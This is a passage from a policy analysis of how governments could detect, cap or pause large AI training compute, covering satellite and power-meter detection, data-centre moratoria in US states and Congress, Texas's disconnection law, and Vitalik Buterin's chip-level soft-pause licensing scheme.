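These checks only work on data centres that inspectors know about. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The cooling equipment is the most useful sign, and it changes with the size of the site. The table gives descriptions and counts from Koopmanschap and Barten, along with the time each site would need to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, again assuming 8-bit numbers and 40 per cent of peak speed.

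| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water chillers beside a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 5 months |

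The counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and include data centres of every kind. They are rough, and the top figure is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. (Nobody made a separate estimate for 1 MW, so that row gives only the range between the other two.)

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has a cooling tower on a building that may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings with up to about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no such feature, although it could break the draft treaty's ban in two weeks.

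The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from a single small test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that labels sites as data centres or not. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many data centres in the sample were above 10 MW.

The four missed sites drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test can't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to work. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from one study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

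It's also easier to recognise a data centre in a picture than to find one somewhere in a large country. Epoch AI's researchers said that some data centres will be too obscure to find this way, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. 100 MW is ten times the size at which Clymer's program started to succeed, and the operators of these sites weren't trying to hide them.

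Detection is harder still if an operator hides the chips underground or inside another kind of building and generates its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about four and a half months, while one with 10,000 would need nearly four years.

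Other sensors help only in special cases. Instruments can pick up vibrations from a data centre's cooling equipment, even if it is underground, but they have to be placed nearby, so someone must already suspect the site. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre.

### What electricity meters can find

Electricity records can reveal smaller sites, at least in a country that cooperates. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looked for the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, about 16 H100s. With cooling, such a cluster would draw around 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes.

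Koopmanschap and Barten are pessimistic about finding even 100 H100-equivalents from their electricity use, because a steady load of 100 kilowatts could belong to a cold store or a telephone exchange. Parshall found that steady loads are rarer than this suggests. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their average demand is about half their peak. Chips training a model draw nearly the same power day and night.

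In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six were typically above 90 per cent of their peak. If the same share held for the roughly 490,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 4,000 to visit. (The sample wasn't representative, and a model of the national building stock gave a far lower number.)

Utilities already do something similar. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from power lines with those from customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site drew about as much power as a 16-chip cluster, and the utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

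A careful operator would put undeclared chips behind the meter of a large electricity customer, where they would be a small part of the load. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip cluster. Meter readings can't show which of these sites hide a cluster, so inspectors would have to visit sites at random.

The table gives the number of visits needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, assuming that an inspector always notices the chips. The first row extends Parshall's method to the draft treaty's ban.

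| Size of the secret training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 91,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 |

A large secret training run is easier to catch than a small one because it needs many hiding places, each with a host, an internet connection and someone to repair the machines. A lower threshold bans more training, but the smallest illegal runs would then need only a couple of rooms. Inspectors could enforce a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP with about 3,000 visits a year, whereas a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 90,000. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

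Even Parshall's figure for 10²⁶ rises to about 6,700 inspections if the operator uses hosts much larger than necessary.

These searches would intrude on many people who have nothing to do with AI. Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, has sued over the practice. Parshall leaves most of the legal questions aside, but expects commercial meters to raise fewer problems than household ones.

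The bigger limitation is that Parshall assumes honest meter data and ignores power generated off the grid. The method might let the American government catch a private company cheating. It would be much less useful to China for checking on the American government, which could alter the records before handing them over.

### Military sites and states that refuse

Military data centres are the hardest declared sites to inspect because visits could expose information that would help an enemy in a war, a problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

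Declaring where the sites are should be easier than letting inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A government could also keep its large AI clusters in separate buildings, away from command centres and weapons. Inspectors could then rely mainly on sensors and a trusted cluster that reported only whether the site complied. That result would be reliable only if the equipment was, and armed forces have more reason than most companies to suspect that foreign equipment is being used to spy on them.

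*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. It concludes that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, have much poorer prospects because they face severe political obstacles. A treaty on large training runs could leave out most of those devices, since a drone carries far too little computing power to train a leading model.

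*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods by whether they need little or no access, the suspected state's permission, or special rules for hardware. If the state refuses all inspections, other governments lose site visits, and probably electricity records and surveillance flights too. Satellites still work, but mostly for large sites. For anything smaller, other governments would depend on spies, defectors and sales records.

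Other states could also treat a refusal to allow inspections as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and an agreement on AI could make obstruction a violation in itself. This gives states a strong reason to cooperate. But a refusal doesn't prove guilt, as Iraq's case showed, so it could justify sanctions or closer surveillance but would be weak grounds for an air strike.

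### Switching the chips off

If inspectors find a data centre but can't tell what its chips are doing, they can ask the owner to turn them off. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, this happens whenever the technical body decides its methods can't give enough assurance. Inspectors or approved equipment would then continuously confirm that the chips stayed off.

Checking that chips have no power is much simpler than working out what they are computing, because a chip without power computes nothing. Inspectors don't need to see code, data or weights, so this method could suit a military site whose owner wanted to keep its work secret. They would have to monitor the chips' own power supply, since a data centre with generators could keep running after it was disconnected from the grid. They would also have to count or seal the chips to make sure nobody moves them elsewhere.

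Cutting the power stops the owner from using the chips for anything, including medicine, weather forecasts and other purposes the treaty allows. At $30,000 each, 100,000 idle H100s would be $3 billion of unused equipment. While it lasts, a power-off stops permitted uses as completely as an air strike would, but it harms nobody physically and the owner can get the chips back. Scher and colleagues see the threat of a power-off as a reason to accept supervision, because a country can keep using its chips as long as others can check them. That could persuade a cloud company, but an army that depended on its AI might well refuse both supervision and a power-off.

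Chips that have been powered off are also easy to switch back on without permission. If a government expelled the inspectors and restarted 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could exceed the draft treaty's computing limit in a day and a half.

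## Limits on electricity and data-centre construction

Governments can also limit AI from outside the building, through the electricity supply or planning permission, without sending an inspector to look at the chips. American towns and states adopted many such limits in 2025 and 2026, mostly to protect electricity bills, water and air. The limits work in three ways:

- A ban or pause on construction stops new data centres but usually leaves existing ones running.
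- A power cap sets the most electricity that one site may draw.
- A duty to disconnect lets a site run normally until the grid operator orders it off.

### Bans and pauses on construction

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. According to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (2026), voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped data centres, for example by rezoning land. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.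 Nine of the 41 votes were only advisory.

Many local governments had acted to limit data-centre construction before the election. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). By August, at least one city or county in each of most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

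In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more until officials finish studying the effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that Hochul expects the study to take about a year but that her order has no deadline. The order exempts some data centres, including those that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education.

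The state legislature had already passed a one-year pause with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). In early December, residents and environmental groups were still urging Hochul to sign stricter rules, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

Maine nearly became the first state to pause construction of large data centres. Its legislature passed a bill to pause projects above 20 megawatts (Governing, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, though MultiState reported that she conceded a moratorium would be "appropriate" given what large data centres had done to electricity rates and the environment in other states.

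Few of the people behind these measures were trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility bills, water and air pollution, and companies building in Black and Latino neighbourhoods without asking residents. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also reports complaints about noise and the loss of land, and cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

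Politicians are more cautious than voters. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, examined the stated positions of 393 newly elected members of Congress and found that 62 per cent supported regulation or conditions on data centres. Only 16 per cent (23 per cent of Democrats and 3 per cent of Republicans) supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. President Trump defended the industry before the election, according to Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*.

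### The moratorium bill in Congress

A few national politicians want to stop construction because of AI itself. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium, shortly after more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for one. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026. In June she introduced the House version with nine co-sponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

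The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would freeze the building and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. The bill opens with warnings about lost jobs and mass surveillance, and with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

A site of any size counts as an AI data centre if its owner develops or runs AI models there "at scale". A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either has liquid cooling for its hardware or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. This physical test is quite well chosen, because two eight-H100 servers together draw about 20 kilowatts and Nvidia's newest racks draw more than 100, whereas a rack of ordinary servers usually draws much less.

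The conditions for lifting the freeze go well beyond AI safety, so solving the problem of dangerous AI would not be enough to end it. Congress would first have to pass laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release. Other laws would have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public, and ensure that new data centres didn't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. The sites would also have to create union jobs, and nearby communities would get a veto.

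The bill would also require quarterly public reports on each site's energy, water, noise and wages. The reports wouldn't have to include how many chips a site had or how much training its owner did there, the figures someone worried about superintelligence would want most.

Even a complete halt to data-centre construction would take a while to restrict the largest training runs, because existing hardware could support much larger ones. If OpenAI put all the hardware it had at the end of 2025 into one 100-day run, that run could be about 12 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, equal to roughly a year and a half of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate. This is an upper limit, since OpenAI would have to stop serving its users and link many sites together.

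### How much training fits under a power cap

Four Ohio towns, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, voted in November to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, effectively capping the power each new site can use.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figures put 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site can hold about 100,000. If they use 16-bit numbers and sustain 40 per cent of their peak speed, their combined speed is

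100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

At that speed the site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. With 8-bit numbers, it would take about two weeks.

None of the thresholds that American lawmakers have chosen would rule out a very large training run. The table shows how long a site at each threshold would need to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run using 8-bit numbers.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat GPT-6 Astra's run |
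|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | Bills in Maine, New York and Congress | 20,000 | 22 months |
| 25 MW | Four Ohio towns | 25,000 | 18 months |
| 50 MW | New York's executive order | 50,000 | 9 months |
| 75 MW | Parts of a Texas law on disconnection | 75,000 | 6 months |

An 18-month delay is useful if the developer has only one site. But a company could build a 25-megawatt data centre in each of the four Ohio towns and train one model across all of them. The slower links between towns would slow training somewhat, though developers keep getting better at training across multiple sites. A low cap also encourages companies to build smaller sites, which satellites tend to miss.

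Better chips weaken the cap further. The gain in computation per watt from Nvidia's A100 to its B200 works out at about 32 per cent a year. This comes on top of *r*, the factor by which the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, a cap that starts at *P* megawatts would have to fall after *t* years to

*P* / (1.32 × *r*)ᵗ

The next table applies this to a 100-megawatt site that always has the latest chips. It uses *r* = 3, which is near the bottom of the published estimates.

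| Years from now | H100-equivalents in 100 MW | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP (16-bit) | Cap that would hold abilities constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW |
| 2 | 170,000 | 17 days | 6.4 MW |
| 4 | 300,000 | 10 days | 0.4 MW |

After four years, the cap would have fallen to roughly the amount of power a large supermarket uses. Better training methods account for a factor of 81 in this fall, and better chips for a factor of 3. A power cap therefore loses effectiveness for the same reason as a cap on training, but slightly faster because chips also improve.

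The Sanders bill's ban on upgrades might keep the hardware at existing sites at its present speed, if "upgrading" covers replacing old chips with new ones. The bill doesn't define the word, so the owners would probably argue that swapping a server is maintenance.

Checking a power cap reveals very little about the site. The utility already meters the electricity, and the total shows roughly how big a data centre is without exposing its code, data or customers. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this should make a power cap easier to accept than most kinds of inspection, even for a military site. The parties would still need a way to check for on-site generators.

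### The duty to disconnect in Texas

Texas already has a law that lets utilities cut off large data centres. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texan homes without electricity while nearby industrial plants kept running. Since then, companies have asked to connect very large new data centres. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, forecast that demand would grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030. The highest demand in 2024 was 86 gigawatts.

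One of the law's four stated aims is to protect households from blackouts by making large users share the cuts. The others concern costs, reliability and better forecasts, and none has anything to do with dangerous AI. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* passed the state Senate by 31 votes to 0 and the House by 103 to 25 in 2025. It creates three separate arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who it covers | When it applies | Notice |
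|---|---|---|---|
| Forced cuts | Customers connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | Firm load shed, when ERCOT orders blackouts to save the grid | No fixed period, but the utility must confer with the customer where feasible |
| Backup power | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose generators can meet at least half their demand | A grid emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the help it can buy | "Reasonable notice" |
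| Paid cuts | Customers of at least 75 MW that volunteer | An expected emergency | At least 24 hours |

(Transmission voltage is the high voltage of long-distance power lines, which supply very large customers directly.)

The cut-off equipment for the forced cuts must be in place before the customer connects. That section of the law sets no minimum size, although Utility Dive reported that the cuts apply only to sites of 75 megawatts or more. In *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the law firm Butler Snow also reads the section as covering every non-critical customer that connects at transmission voltage after the end of 2025.

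The energy industry reacted fairly warmly. Analysts at the research firm Capstone told clients that the law would give power producers and data centres "regulatory certainty". Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG said that it should prevent a repeat of 2021, but that data centres would need advance warning of paid cuts because they contain billions of dollars' worth of sensitive equipment. He said that some data-centre operators were open to reducing their demand voluntarily and others resisted. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies, welcomed a rule that makes customers disclose duplicate connection requests. These reactions come mostly from power companies and their analysts, so they are weaker evidence of AI developers' views.

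Several features probably made the law easier to accept. The forced cuts apply only to new connections, so a company knows about them before it builds. They cover steelworks as well as data centres, unless the plant counts as critical. ERCOT can order them only in an emergency that everyone can observe, and it pays for the more frequent voluntary cuts. A switch for AI emergencies could copy most of these features, but agreeing on when to use it would be much harder. Instruments detect a grid emergency within seconds, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a model is dangerous.

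Such a switch could cover a large amount of computing power. Aurora Energy Research forecasts 35 gigawatts of data-centre capacity on the Texas grid by 2030, according to Utility Dive. If all of that capacity were used for AI chips, it could run about 35 million H100-equivalents at the present power per chip, more than the world had at the end of 2025.

As a safety measure, though, the Texas law has gaps. ERCOT has no authority to use it in response to an AI system's behaviour. Older connections are exempt from the forced cuts. Generators could keep the chips running after a utility disconnects them from the grid, and the backup-power rule lets the customer choose this option. A developer whose training run lost power could restart it from the last checkpoint when the electricity returned, and might lose only the hours of the blackout.

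### Do these limits hit the right target?

The sponsors of the federal bill argue that AI is changing faster than Congress can understand it, and that a pause would give democracy time to catch up. They also point out that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if others did too.

Limits on electricity have a better technical justification than the one their proponents give. A cap on training runs leaves out experiments and AI agents that do research, but a limit on total electricity covers every use. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which model is dangerous, and it has far more public support than a treaty on superintelligence.

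A meter measures how much electricity a data centre uses, but not whether it is used to train a dangerous model or recommend videos, so a limit on electricity stops both. It might even stop the harmless uses first, because the price of data-centre space rises when it is scarce, and the companies building the most advanced models can pay more than a university or a small medical firm. New York's exemptions protect some of these users, but they also give developers a reason to claim that a site is mainly for medicine, which meter readings can't disprove.

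A freeze would benefit companies that already own large data centres, because new competitors couldn't build any. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrating power applies here, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

Developers can also build elsewhere. Some experts told Utility Dive that 80 to 90 per cent of the data centres in American connection queues will never be built, partly because developers request power in several places for the same project. A developer that loses a vote in Ohio may therefore already have an application somewhere else. A statewide pause is harder to avoid than a town's, but *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) found that AI advocates mainly feared that other states would copy New York's pause.

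A national freeze could push data centres abroad. The federal bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. That could put strong pressure on countries that rely on American chips, but it would do little about Huawei's chips. China might well see the ban as an attempt to hold it back, since the US Commerce Department would enforce it and decide which foreign laws were comparable.

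Most people who support these limits do so for reasons other than AI safety, which is perhaps the biggest problem for safety campaigners. A company could build its own clean power plant, recycle its water and pay every household nearby. Many voters might then welcome the data centre, even though a model trained there would be just as dangerous. Safety campaigners can back the same ballot measure as people angry about their electricity bills, but they can't count on those people to keep supporting the limit once bills fall.

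A moratorium also burdens people every day, including those whose computing harms nobody, whereas a switch for AI hardware is a fairly small burden until someone uses it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers such a switch to a moratorium.

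## A shared switch that could cut the world's AI computing for a year or two

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes a way to "soft-pause" AI. If AI became dangerous, international bodies could cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Until then, everyone could use their chips as usual. He thinks one year of work in a recognised emergency could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

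He would rather make people legally liable for harm done by the AI they use, sell or develop, and would turn to the switch only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

Buterin chose to limit hardware partly because of SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. California's governor vetoed it in 2024. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers began shifting computing from training to inference. Buterin also thinks armed forces are most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules. A switch in the chips would cover both training and inference, whoever owned the chips.

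### One licence for every chip

The switch relies on digital signatures. Each signing body has a secret key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature is genuine. Buterin's design would work roughly like this:

1. Manufacturers put a small security module in all new industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices such as laptops.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign a message that lets AI hardware run for another week. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties.
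3. Owners download the signatures and pass them to their machines.
4. The module checks the signatures. If all three are genuine, the machine keeps running. If even one is missing, it stops.

The message doesn't name a particular machine, so the same three signatures work on every machine in the world. To exempt one country's army from a pause, the bodies would have to produce signatures that anyone with a copy could use.

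They might still give the army its signatures in secret, but Buterin's optional check would prevent this. The module would require proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, a public record that many computers copy and nobody can alter unnoticed.

Other features protect people outside the AI industry. Covering only industrial hardware avoids putting kill switches in people's laptops, and aiming to cut less than 100 per cent of computing means nobody has to force small countries to join. Buterin also thinks weekly renewal is inconvenient enough that governments would struggle to extend it to consumer devices.

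A machine's owner reveals almost nothing, since anyone can download the signatures without saying how many chips they have, where the chips are or what they are computing. This should appeal to armed forces, although they would depend on foreign institutions for permission to use their own computers.

A government could also evade the switch by ordering chips for its army without the module. Buterin would use random checks to catch this, so some inspectors would need access to military sites after all. The line between industrial and consumer hardware isn't fixed. Some hobbyists run old data-centre servers at home, so the switch would eventually affect servers in a few private homes.

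### How a chip can enforce a licence

The underlying mechanism is called offline licensing because the chip never needs an internet connection. Someone could bring the licence to it on a memory stick. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described the idea in 2024 as a way to enforce export controls. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, because the regulator would refuse to renew it.

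The same year, James Petrie proposed a version for chips that people already own, which would add licensing by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. He thought this could be done within about a year for chips with certain common security features, which Nvidia's H100 appears to have. But someone with physical access to the chip and the right equipment might get around the firmware.

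*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that addresses physical attacks. The design spreads thousands of independent "security blocks" across each chip. Each block generates a random number, and the regulator has to sign a licence that matches it. The block then checks the signature with the regulator's public key. An old licence can't be reused because the next random number will be different.

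The large number of blocks makes tampering much harder. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of defeating each of 1,000 blocks, and the blocks failed independently, the chance of defeating them all would be about 1 in 23,000. But the blocks would not fail independently if they all shared a design flaw, which is a good reason to mix several kinds. Petrie describes some variants that manufacturers could add.

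Petrie's random numbers are hard to combine with Buterin's shared licence. If every chip generates its own number, the regulator has to answer each chip separately and can refuse any of them. This helps catch smuggled chips, but it makes exemptions possible again.

A shared licence needs another defence against reuse, such as a week number and a clock that the owner can't reset. A simple counter of used licences wouldn't be enough, because a chip that had been idle for 30 weeks before a pause could run on 30 unused licences while everyone else's chips were off.

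The technology is still at an early stage. Petrie's security blocks use standard circuit components, so existing factories should be able to make them. But his paper presents a design and an analysis of attacks, not a finished chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats offline licensing as a future option.

Intel set a simpler commercial precedent in 2023, when it began selling server processors with extra features that stayed locked until the customer bought a licence. Those customers had little reason to attack the lock with laboratory equipment, but a government cut off from its AI would have a very strong one.

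### How many years of growth a cut would undo

If the world's AI computing grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a pause leaves a share *s* of it running, the number of years of growth undone is

log(1 / *s*) / log(*g*)

Epoch AI's figures give two values for *g*: 2.6 for capacity in 8-bit operations and 4.6 for capacity to run AI agents.

The last three rows of the table show how long algorithmic progress would take to cancel out the cut in computing, at rates from the range of published estimates.

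| | 90 per cent cut | 99 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Growth undone, if computing grows 2.6-fold a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Growth undone, if computing grows 4.6-fold a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Time to cancel the cut, with 3-fold algorithmic progress a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Time to cancel the cut, with 10-fold progress | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| Time to cancel the cut, with 60-fold progress | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

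If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, a 90 per cent cut in computing would just about offset the gains made during a two-year pause. Progress would probably slow, since researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments. Buterin himself calls the switch a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer now may need only a laptop five years later.

The end of a pause could also be dangerous. If factories kept making chips at the usual rate for two years, the world would have about 6.8 times as much AI computing when the signatures resumed, and owners could switch it all on in the same week. A plan would therefore need to limit production during the pause or bring the chips back gradually.

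It also matters who keeps the remaining chips. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold during 2026, it reached about 52 million H100-equivalents by year's end. A 99 per cent cut would leave about 520,000 running. They would pose little danger if they were scattered among millions of small owners, but a single owner could use them for nearly four 100-day training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's at once.

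China has about a tenth of the AI computing sold since 2022. A switch covering every other country could therefore meet Buterin's 90 per cent target and leave China with nearly all the working AI chips. The American government would hardly agree to that, so the scheme needs China to take part.

The same calculation shows how long the switch would take to become useful. Suppose every new chip had a module from today, and none of today's chips wore out. If the world's AI computing grew 2.6-fold a year, chips without a module would still provide 38 per cent of it after one year and 15 per cent after two. A 90 per cent cut would become possible after 2.4 years, and a 99 per cent cut after 4.8 years.

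Even then, the switch could only reduce the world's computing to today's level, because all of today's chips would keep running. Each year of delay raises that minimum by a factor of 2.6. Firmware updates could lower it, but only if chip owners installed them, and an owner who wanted to keep training through a pause would have good reason not to.

### A switch or a moratorium?

In December 2025, Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that Buterin replied on X, arguing that instead of slowing AI immediately, people should build a pause button that could cut computing by 90 to 99 per cent if the risks became more acute.

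A worldwide moratorium on new AI hardware lasting 2.4 years would leave the world with as much AI computing as it has today. So would 2.4 years of unlimited growth followed by a 90 per cent cut using the switch. But with the switch, people benefit from the extra chips in the meantime, and can keep using them if the danger never appears.

But developers would also use the extra chips to train more powerful models, and those models would still exist after the chips were turned off. People would lose computing they had come to depend on, which is harder than never having had it. The switch is therefore better if the warning comes before anyone trains a dangerous model, and otherwise the moratorium is safer.

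Buterin may have moved closer to the moratorium's supporters since then. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* in November that Buterin backed slowing the race to build data centres. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, has shifted his focus the other way, from data centres to chips. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI itself, and that stopping AI means targeting the chips.

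### What else a pause button needs

Al Ramiah and colleagues treat offline licensing as one part of a larger system. They group its measures under three headings and think a pause would collapse if any of the three were missing.

| Type | Measures |
|---|---|
| Technical | Caps on the operations hardware may perform, offline licences, chips that work only in fixed groups, and locks that restrict the use of a model |
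| Tracking | Monitoring of key materials, a worldwide register of chips, records of who has held each chip, and identity checks on buyers |
| Regulatory | Export controls and limits on chip production |

A licence in the chip can't stop a factory from making chips without one, so the technical measures need a register and limits on production.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system with income tax. The tax code sets the rate, employers withhold tax before paying workers, and auditors look for fraud afterwards. An offline licence resembles withholding because it prevents a violation instead of punishing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the measures, particularly changes to hardware, aren't ready to use, and they don't assume that governments are willing to adopt them.

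Their pause would also be narrower than Buterin's. It would stop only training runs above a set amount of computing, whereas Buterin's switch stops everything on the hardware it covers. A narrower pause needs hardware or inspectors that can identify which work to stop. Buterin's modules only need to check three signatures, so they would be much easier to build.

### The case for preparing now

Barnett argues that governments should preserve the ability to restrain AI even if they see no reason to use it yet. The steps he recommends would be a fairly small burden today, while several of the changes that could remove this ability are very hard to reverse. He rates algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo, and the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI as difficult to undo. A government that refuses international inspections, however,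 can later allow them.

Nobody knows where the points of no return are. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal that may come too late.

He recommends that governments find existing stocks of chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and fund research on monitoring. Developers would have to report their hardware, their models' abilities and any serious incidents. The United States and China would start exchanging information about their data centres and AI systems. His closest equivalent to Buterin's switch is a chip that works only while its location can be verified.

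Dependence on AI is a political problem as well as a technical one. As hospitals, armies and ordinary companies come to rely on AI, any restraint would do more harm in the short term. Investors have also put money into data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and AI companies can lobby to protect that investment.

The argument is convincing for registers and research, which cost little and are useful for many purposes. Some of the other steps have bigger drawbacks. Barnett would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent computing from cloud companies. That would keep chips in a few large sites, but it would also give more power to the five American companies that already own most of the chips.

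A switch carries an additional risk, because someone might use it without good reason. Let *p* be the chance that the world will need a pause, *B* the harm the pause would prevent, and *C* the cost of building the switch. Let *q* be the chance of a needless pause and *H* the harm that one would do. Building the switch is worthwhile if

*pB* > *C* + *qH*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *C* is negligible, *p* is 5 per cent and *q* is 2 per cent. The switch is then worthwhile if a needed pause prevents at least 0.4 times as much harm as a needless pause causes. For someone who puts *p* at 0.1 per cent, a needed pause would have to prevent at least 20 times as much. People who fear extinction will think *B* is large enough either way, so they will mainly ask whether the switch would work, while sceptics have more reason to worry about *q*.

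### Hospitals, companies and other users

Buterin writes that "merely having the capability to soft-pause would cause little harm to developers", though using it would harm a great many people. A hospital that ran a small model on ordinary office computers could keep using it, but one that relied on a cloud service would lose access within a week, as would companies that relied on cloud AI to answer customers or write software.

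The rule against exemptions causes this problem, because a system that can't exempt a favoured army can't exempt a hospital either. A full pause would therefore be one of the bluntest measures available.

A possible compromise is to ration running time. Each weekly licence could let every machine run for 17 hours instead of 168, which is also a 90 per cent cut. Hospitals could save their hours for urgent work, and nobody would get special treatment.

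Large developers could compensate by using more chips. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need about 1.4 million H100s to finish in 100 days under this rule, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Rationing would therefore have to be much stricter or be combined with a limit on training.

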